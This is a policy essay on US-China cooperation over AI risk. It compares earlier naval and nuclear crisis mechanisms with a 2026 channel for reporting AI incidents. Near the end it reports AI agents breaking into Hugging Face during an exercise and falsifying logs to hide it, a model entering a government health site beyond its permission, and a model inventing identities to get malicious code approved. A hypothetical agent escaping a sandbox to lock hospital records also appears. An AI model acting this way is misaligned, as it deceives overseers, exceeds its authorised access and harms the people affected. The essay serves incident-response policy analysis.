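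Zhang's point is a weak objection to the agreement, which was meant to stop sailors from starting a war by mistake and didn't require the two navies to stop competing. The evidence supports the claim that dangerous encounters fell, but doesn't establish by how much. The agreement has also lasted. American and Russian officers held their annual meeting in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), although Russian aircraft had made several dangerously close passes by then.

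### Reporting accidents after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted a treaty on reporting such accidents. It took effect on 27 October, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The process was quick partly because only three states had to accept the treaty before it took effect.

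Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter to another state's safety. It must tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. This applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", and to fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of radioactive material. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organisations.

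The list does not include nuclear weapons, but a separate article lets states report other nuclear accidents if they choose. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have all said they intend to report accidents with weapons. The 1971 agreement obliges the United States and Russia to warn each other of weapons incidents that could lead to war, whereas China has made only the voluntary promise.

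Leaving out weapons made the convention easier to accept, because no government had to reveal where it kept them. Another weakness is that the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having an accident. The quantities were small, so Russia might not have had to report one anyway. A large release is harder to hide because other countries' instruments can detect it, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl in 1986.

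### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence officials since 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and opened a line for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland conclude in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that Beijing rarely uses these lines in a crisis.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
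|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
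| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and the top general cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

In the 2001 case, the Chinese pilot died and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. The case is an example of slow diplomacy more than of a failed hotline, because the defence line did not exist yet and the ambassador in Beijing made the call.

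The crisis hotline between the American and Chinese militaries was working in 2023 when China refused a US call. China's defence ministry said it had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), a caller must first send a request, and the other side has at least 48 hours to answer it. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings, but on anything sensitive they promised to call back and then did nothing. By contrast, staff at the American and Russian centres for exchanging nuclear notifications test their line every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023).

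Freeman and McFarland describe an argument, common among specialists, that Beijing sees crisis lines and codes of conduct as "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, the rules encourage American operations near China's coast by making them safer, when China wants them to stop. The two governments also disagree about the law. Washington thinks it may gather intelligence anywhere beyond China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, while Beijing objects to such activity within 200 nautical miles. The Soviet Union had a large ocean-going navy and wanted the same freedom of movement as the United States, so the 1972 rules protected both fleets. China, by contrast, has had no real equivalent off California to the American patrols near its own coast.

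This argument fits the 2001 and 2009 surveillance cases well but the 2023 case badly, because the balloon was Chinese and had flown over the United States. China may have refused that call to show displeasure, as American officials believed. Its command system may also be partly responsible, since officers below the top leadership have little authority to speak to foreigners, and agreeing on a reply can take days. A text line might help, because a junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without answering it. The 1963 hotline used telegraph messages partly to give each side time to read them before responding.

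The United States also had objections to making rules with China. Pedrozo argued in 2012 against copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement, partly because it would treat China's navy as the equal of America's, and the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger share of its country's military budget. This is a clear case of concern about relative gains, even though such an agreement limits neither side's forces. Much of this argument is out of date, because China had no aircraft carriers in service when he wrote and now has three. His other objection has held up better. An agreement between navies would not cover the coastguard vessels, fishing boats and other civilian ships that carry out much of the harassment.

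In 2014, the United States and China accepted non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China has often been willing to negotiate such measures, especially when it wants to repair relations after a crisis. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it will answer US calls during the next crisis. This is also a reason for caution about the planned communication line for AI alerts.

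### When a rival's safety helps

A state has reason to make its rival safer because the rival's accidents can hurt others. A stolen Soviet missile could have destroyed an American city, so locks on Soviet missiles were an absolute gain for the United States. The locks also gave the Soviet Union nothing obvious to use against America, so even a government with a high k, the weight it gives to a rival's larger gain, would have had little to fear.

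The reasoning is less secure if the rival responds by taking more risks. Suppose state B runs n patrols a year near state A. Each patrol does A some harm e even if nothing goes wrong, for example by gathering intelligence. It also has a probability p of an accident that costs A an amount d. The total harm to A is

n × (e + p × d)

A safety measure lowers p, but A still loses if n rises enough. In the table, B starts with 100 patrols, an accident costs A 10, and the measure halves its probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

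| Harm from each patrol without an accident (e) | Total harm before | Total harm after, with 100 patrols | Extra patrols that cancel A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 15 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 35 | 14% |

If A fears only accidents, B has to double its patrols before the measure leaves A worse off, but an increase of 14 per cent is enough if A mainly dislikes the patrols themselves. The last row resembles China's view of American surveillance. If the Chinese government expected safer patrols to become more frequent, it could reject the rules because they would leave it worse off than before, even if it did not care about relative gains.

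Nuclear locks can also encourage riskier behavior. RAND reports that American policymakers withheld these locks from Pakistan because they feared that Pakistan, with better control over its weapons, would keep them at a higher level of readiness, and that the total risk would rise. RAND gives the same warning about sharing AI safety methods with China. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, and a government that doesn't want to share for other reasons can easily exaggerate it.

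A rival may also find the danger useful. Freeman and McFarland cite Chinese writings that present crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. They also report that Hu Bo of Peking University thinks China, as the weaker military power, cannot act as openly and freely as the United States in setting up crisis mechanisms. A weaker state may prefer to keep a stronger one unsure of what will happen if its ships come too close.

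China did use the defence line in the autumn of 2020, when it seems to have feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not planning an attack. Milley knew of China's worry because unofficial contacts had already passed it on to the Pentagon.

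## Joint AI safety research and common testing standards

AI safety work is often harder to share than the simple coded locks for nuclear weapons that the United States described to the Soviet Union in 1962, because a technique that makes an AI system safer may also make it more useful.

Rivals could still compare methods of evaluating models, or agree on risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They could also develop tools to verify what a developer claims about a model, or do joint research on making systems reliable. A government can choose among these options, some of which would help a rival much less than others.

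### Which research helps a rival least

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of work against four risks. They asked whether cooperation in each area could:

- advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones;
- improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own;
- reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks;
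- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
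| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a list of what a developer should test before releasing a model. They score best because they reveal only what everybody already knows.

Verification tools might confirm how much computing power a developer used, or which data it trained a model on. States that build these tools together can agree beforehand what the tools will reveal. The parties to the Open Skies Treaty did this when they agreed on the resolution of the sensors that aircraft could use to observe each other's territory. One partner might still hide a flaw in a tool so that it could later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

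This kind of work has a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these measurements helped the two countries make progress on arms control.

Evaluations are riskier because a serious test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack requires expert knowledge of those subjects. Infrastructure means shared software and computers. A shared computing cluster, a modest version of the joint laboratory that some proposals call for, could run safety experiments but also train a dangerous model.

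Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation, without ruling out the other two areas. Their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. No rating is worse than moderate, so the ratings are more useful for comparing areas than for deciding whether any area is safe enough. Many of the low risk ratings assume that the partners will avoid the sensitive parts of an area. For example, the risk that verification research will help a rival is rated "minimal" partly because the partners can choose to check only properties that all of them already know about.

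The method also leaves out benefits. Protocols may be the safest area mainly because they contain little new knowledge, in which case a state may not gain much from sharing them. All 22 authors work at institutions in Europe or North America, and Chinese officials might worry more about verification tools, which could reveal how few advanced chips their developers have. A low rating for research on such tools doesn't mean that states would let foreigners use them in their data centres, where Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off would apply.

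### A shared test and a shared training method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety work that also improves capabilities. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second would rate highly. This helps the model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, but it also makes the model a much better product. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original with 175 billion.

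A protocol for testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen has no such effect. It might specify how many volunteers attempt the task, how long they have, and what result would require extra safeguards.

Grieco's formula shows why this matters. Suppose that each country gains 2 when both have safer systems, and that the United States already has whatever it shares, so any gain in capability goes to China alone. (The numbers are invented.)

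| What the United States shares | US gain | China's gain | The United States agrees if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test protocol | 2 | 2 | no limit |
| A test protocol and a technique for getting better results from a model | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| A training method that China lacks | 2 | 5 | 0.67 |

The United States gains the same 2 in each case. It would share the protocol however much it feared China, but even a fairly low sensitivity to gaps would stop it from sharing the training method. RLHF has been public for years, so sharing it now would give China nothing. The last row applies only to methods that American developers still keep secret.

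The middle row matters because testing and training partly overlap. To find out how dangerous a model is, evaluators have to get the best possible performance from it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A set of hacking tasks written for a test could also be used as training material.

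Governments can reduce this risk by sharing the procedure but keeping the tasks secret. They may also be able to run tests in secure computing environments that hide one side's test data from the other. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government, began working with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

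RAND advised in January 2025 that it would be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk management, thresholds for dangerous behavior, and how to run a safety institute.

Its most convincing example is interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, largely to check that the model is safe. In a few cases, this research has also inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is most valuable to developers who are short of chips, including the Chinese developers that American export controls are meant to hold back. Shared safety research could therefore undo some of the controls' effect.

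The main objection is that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same things themselves. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is reasonable because the whole American lead is perhaps six to nine months.

RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols but disagree about verification. Verification is highly technical, but Bucknall and colleagues rate it as giving a rival little. Avoiding cooperation on it would have a serious drawback, because a limit on frontier AI would need tools to check compliance. RAND also accepts that non-technical help could encourage China to take more risks. The likely gain in a rival's capabilities is therefore a better test of what to share than whether the subject is technical. RAND's rule is easier to apply, however, because nobody can be sure beforehand which research will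 improve capabilities.

Non-technical exchanges may also produce more equal gains. RAND thinks the United States clearly leads in technical safety but could learn from China's experience of regulating AI.

### Whose standard to adopt

Once governments decide to share a test, they face Krasner's problem of choosing among several rules, any of which they would all prefer to having no rule. Each will want the test its own firms' products already pass, because those firms will then have nothing to change, while their competitors may have to redesign their products.

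China's rules for chatbots show how a testing requirement can favour some firms. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file their models with the internet regulator and submit a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. A February 2024 technical standard sets out the tests, many of which concern political content. Under the same standard, companies that build on another firm's model are to use one filed with the regulator.

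The leading American models were not on file with Chinese regulators, so Apple needed a Chinese partner to offer AI features on iPhones in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen his company. Alibaba clearly gained, but American developers probably lost less than its gain suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China anyway. The case also shows that a common standard would be hard to write, since no American government is likely to accept tests of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

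States can also use international standards to their own advantage. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to base their requirements on international standards, so that those requirements do not favour domestic firms. Bucknall and colleagues write that China can use this to justify making foreign companies follow standards that Chinese firms pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

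The United States also wants to set the standards for testing AI. NIST, the government agency that contains CAISI, is preparing early versions, which it calls "zero drafts", to pass to the private bodies that write the final texts. It does this through a consortium that used to have "AI Safety Institute" in its name and now also promotes AI developed in the United States.

Most of this is commercial competition, which Fearon distinguished from a real relative-gains problem. A standard that favours Alibaba costs American firms sales without making the United States less secure. But a standard for testing military or hacking abilities may make the country less secure. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that the two countries limit their talks on standards to the safety of commercial products.

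### Similar words in Washington and Beijing

That recommendation comes from the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards and company reports. They read them in the original languages, extracted 430 passages, and labelled each with the risk or form of governance it discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

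| Agreement | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
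| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. Limits on computing power, which many proposals to cap AI depend on, are in the bottom row.

Even the stronger agreement is weak evidence that the governments would cooperate. The American side of the comparison relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Shared wording can also hide different concerns. A Chinese state think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but treated this as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order addressed whether a model makes a chemical or biological weapon easier to build.

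A more basic problem is that the documents show what each country wants from its own AI, and two rivals can want the same thing without wanting each other to have it. If anything, a country should fear its rival's gains more when both value the same thing. For example, both countries want to protect their models from theft, but each would consider the other a likely thief.

Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people. They also warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. The study is useful for choosing an agenda once two governments have decided to talk, but it can't be used to predict whether they will.

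### What each government signed

The two governments' decisions on actual agreements are better evidence. Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The table also includes two decisions at the United Nations and one Chinese initiative.

| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
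| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Members of the UN scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
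| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |

In the Bletchley Declaration, both countries recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Six months later, China did not join the Seoul statement and apparently gave no public reason. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) joined other companies in making a set of safety promises.

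The United States changed course under Trump. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", said too much regulation could kill the industry, and warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration there. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. In New Delhi, the American delegation signed a declaration of voluntary initiatives, but its leader, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

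Fear of China's gains explains little of this pattern. None of the summit texts required a state to share a secret or stop a project, so signing could hardly have changed the balance between the United States and China. Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes suggests such a fear, but his main complaint was the cost of regulation to American companies, a loss that doesn't depend on what China gains. The change of government in Washington better explains the refusal in Paris, since China was already a rival when the United States signed in 2023.

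The signatures also have limited value, because signing a text with no obligations shows only that a government doesn't object to the wording.

### Testing among allies

A smaller group of governments has gone beyond declarations by forming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They aimed to align their safety research, testing and guidance, according to a mission statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED).

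The network still has the same ten members, but in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Several American bodies had also dropped "safety" from their names under Trump. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

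The members have also tested models together, using software developed by the British and Singaporean institutes. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations and shared infrastructure as the two riskier areas. Governments have therefore shared the riskier kinds of work with friendly states, while the United States and China have barely begun on the safest kind. This fits Grieco's expectation that a state worries less about an ally's gains than about an adversary's. It also fits the simpler explanation that allies already trust each other with secrets and have agencies used to working together.

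Domestic politics can weaken cooperation even among allies, whatever their views on relative gains. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June and largely ignored it when deciding which models to restrict. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Foreign partners can learn little from an American institute that may not publish its results.

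China is not a member of the network, but it set up its own counterpart to the safety institutes in 2025. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees evaluation as a promising area for U.S.-China cooperation because both countries already do a lot of it and because companies that operate across borders need tests that several governments accept. He doubts that either country would give up the ability to use AI for hacking or other covert operations. The two governments now plan to exchange testing practices through their own AI dialogue, outside the network.

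### China's organisation and the UN panel

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, the organisation aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article doesn't mention common tests or a safety research programme.

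In a speech reported in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning the world's poorer countries. Many of these countries have no frontier developers and need access to AI more than they need tests for it. If WAICO gives them training or cheap systems, it could also win customers for Chinese firms and votes for China on international standards. The United States seeks a similar advantage. Werbach quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who described the American aim as getting the world to run American models on American hardware. This competition gives China and the United States a reason to cooperate with many other countries, but not with each other.

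The United Nations offers a forum that neither power controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report every year on the risks and opportunities of non-military AI. The panel assesses existing research and cannot set rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

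An annual summary of published research gives China almost nothing it could use against the United States, so this objection was about the UN's authority, not about relative gains. The vote did not stop American scientists from taking part. The panel's members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals. American and Chinese researchers were already used to working together. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American authors of AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

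## The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents

American and Chinese researchers work together, but until 2026 their governments had no agreed way to warn each other of a serious AI accident or attack. In September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a direct line for such warnings, called an incident channel. The channel limits nobody's models and needs no inspectors, so it should be among the easiest kinds of AI cooperation, but the two governments took almost three years to agree on it.

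### From Woodside to Beijing

The idea goes back to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI. In May 2024 the two governments sent delegations to Geneva to discuss AI. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese delegates soon turned the conversation to US export controls on chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

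Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought they were less interested than Americans in building human-level AI, so the danger of losing control of it seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this and thinks China was simply behind. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has won concessions before by pleading that it is behind.

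If Chinese officials really thought the danger was remote, they had little to gain from a warning line and could have lost interest in it without fearing American gains. Raising export controls looks more like hard bargaining, since China may have hoped to get something it wanted in exchange for something the Americans wanted. All the participants the newspaper names are American, and the Chinese delegates may remember the meeting differently.

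The governments reached a narrow understanding on AI and nuclear weapons that November, but Sullivan says Trump's incoming team showed little interest in continuing the talks. They resumed in spring 2026 because of alarm about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that government and industry experts thought could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Washington and Beijing had quietly discussed an emergency line before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

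Mythos made a warning line more valuable to both sides, because such a model could break into hospitals in either country. Mythos also strengthened the American position. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Bessent said in May he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted the United States to set its own best practices and then "roll those out to the world".

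Bessent's remark suggests that a lead can make a government more willing to talk, perhaps because it expects to set the terms. But many American policymakers drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that they gave formal talks almost no support because they saw a winner-take-all race.

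### The agreement of September 2026

Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

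After the visit, both governments published the result in almost identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November".

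The US and China did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. This matters little, since "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Neither government said what counts as an incident, which is a bigger problem.

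Shortly before the summit, each government had treated calls to slow AI development as a trick by the other side. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. They could still agree on a reporting channel because it doesn't slow AI development in either country. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

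At a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture at the same dinner, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list model testing. Bessent's remarks are therefore better evidence of what the United States wanted to discuss than of what China had accepted.

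### The November round

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. The newspaper described the September talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first round, and said officials were preparing the next one through existing trade talks. No other outlet appears to have given that date, and no report of a meeting that day seems to have appeared by early December.

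Alternatively, the round may have taken place at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In September the Korea Times expected this, and according to ifeng, Bessent said in his New York speech that the American side would focus on AI in its talks with China at the summit. But on 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next round as set for November, so he at least did not count Shenzhen as that round.

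The round was most likely delayed or held quietly. Neither government is known to have announced a threshold, a contact point or a first exchange of information. The leaders may discuss the channel themselves, since The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that Trump and Xi would meet again within days.

### What an incident looks like

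Several incidents in 2026 show what a government might have to report. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, a research organisation that investigated, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored.

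Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Until then, a channel that carried only warnings would have been useless, because OpenAI had nothing to tell the US government. The channel must also let an affected country ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI.

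In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. In another case, revealed in August, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

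All these developers are American, which suggests that the United States might at first have more to report than China. It does not show that Chinese agents behave better, since Chinese developers may have had similar accidents without disclosing them.

### What a working channel needs

A government can only warn another about AI incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules differ greatly.

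| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers, under California law | Operators of networks that suffer an incident | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Threshold | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | "Relatively major" or worse, on a four-level scale | Includes deaths, serious harm and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
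| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, up to 15 for other incidents |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Internet regulator, sector regulators or police | The EU's AI Office |

The American column describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. No general federal law obliges AI developers to report accidents, and neither does the voluntary accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September. On 3 December the White House announced dates for hiring auditors and for setting up controls to stop models entering outside systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*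 (2026). These steps might prevent or detect an incident, but they do not oblige a company to tell the government about it.

California's threshold is also high. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers without hurting anybody, its developer might not have to report it under either rule.

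China's rules, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity incidents in general. They require very fast reports, but mainly from the organisation whose network was harmed. If a Chinese company's AI agent damaged a foreign network but not the company's own systems, the company might not have to report it under these rules.

The EU's rules come closest to what a channel would need. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the time limits in the table come from a voluntary code that accompanies the law. The duty applies to American and Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe, so EU officials might hear of an accident before Washington or Beijing did. But none of these laws obliges anyone to warn a rival government. The OECD has published a common format for describing AI incidents, but its use is voluntary.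 AI has no equivalent of the 1986 convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents.

Even with good domestic reports, the two governments would need a shared threshold for warning each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the June incident had happened on a Chinese government site, it would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

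A low threshold for reporting could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them closely, and each message reveals something about the sender. A high threshold delays the warning until after the harm. One solution would be to have technical staff handle ordinary break-ins and reserve urgent messages for attacks on hospitals, power grids and similar systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

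The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need authority to confirm a message and ask questions without waiting for political approval, since China's slow approvals have probably contributed to unanswered calls on older hotlines. A time limit for that first reply would show whether the line works. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would report, or what either would do after an alert.

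### An attack on a hospital

Suppose an American developer is testing whether an agent can find flaws in a copy of hospital software. The agent reaches the open internet through a badly configured connection. It finds a group of hospitals in Chengdu using the same software, and it locks their patient records. Doctors postpone operations, and Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States.

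The hospitals must report the attack to Chinese authorities within hours, but the developer does not yet know about it. If the developer takes a week to find out, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack ended, it may then have another 15 days to tell California's emergency office. The limit is 24 hours if patients' lives are still in danger, and the developer may have no duty to report if nobody was hurt. The office can pass the report to the federal government but does not have to. China could therefore wait more than three weeks for an explanation, while its leaders decide whether an American intelligence agency attacked the hospitals.

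With a working channel, China could ask about the attack on the first day, giving the time it happened and the addresses of the servers. American officials would take these to the company that rents out the servers, which would identify the developer. The developer could then stop the agent and recover the agent's logs. The United States could confirm that the attack was an accident, explain how to unlock the records, and keep a technician on the line until the hospitals were working again.

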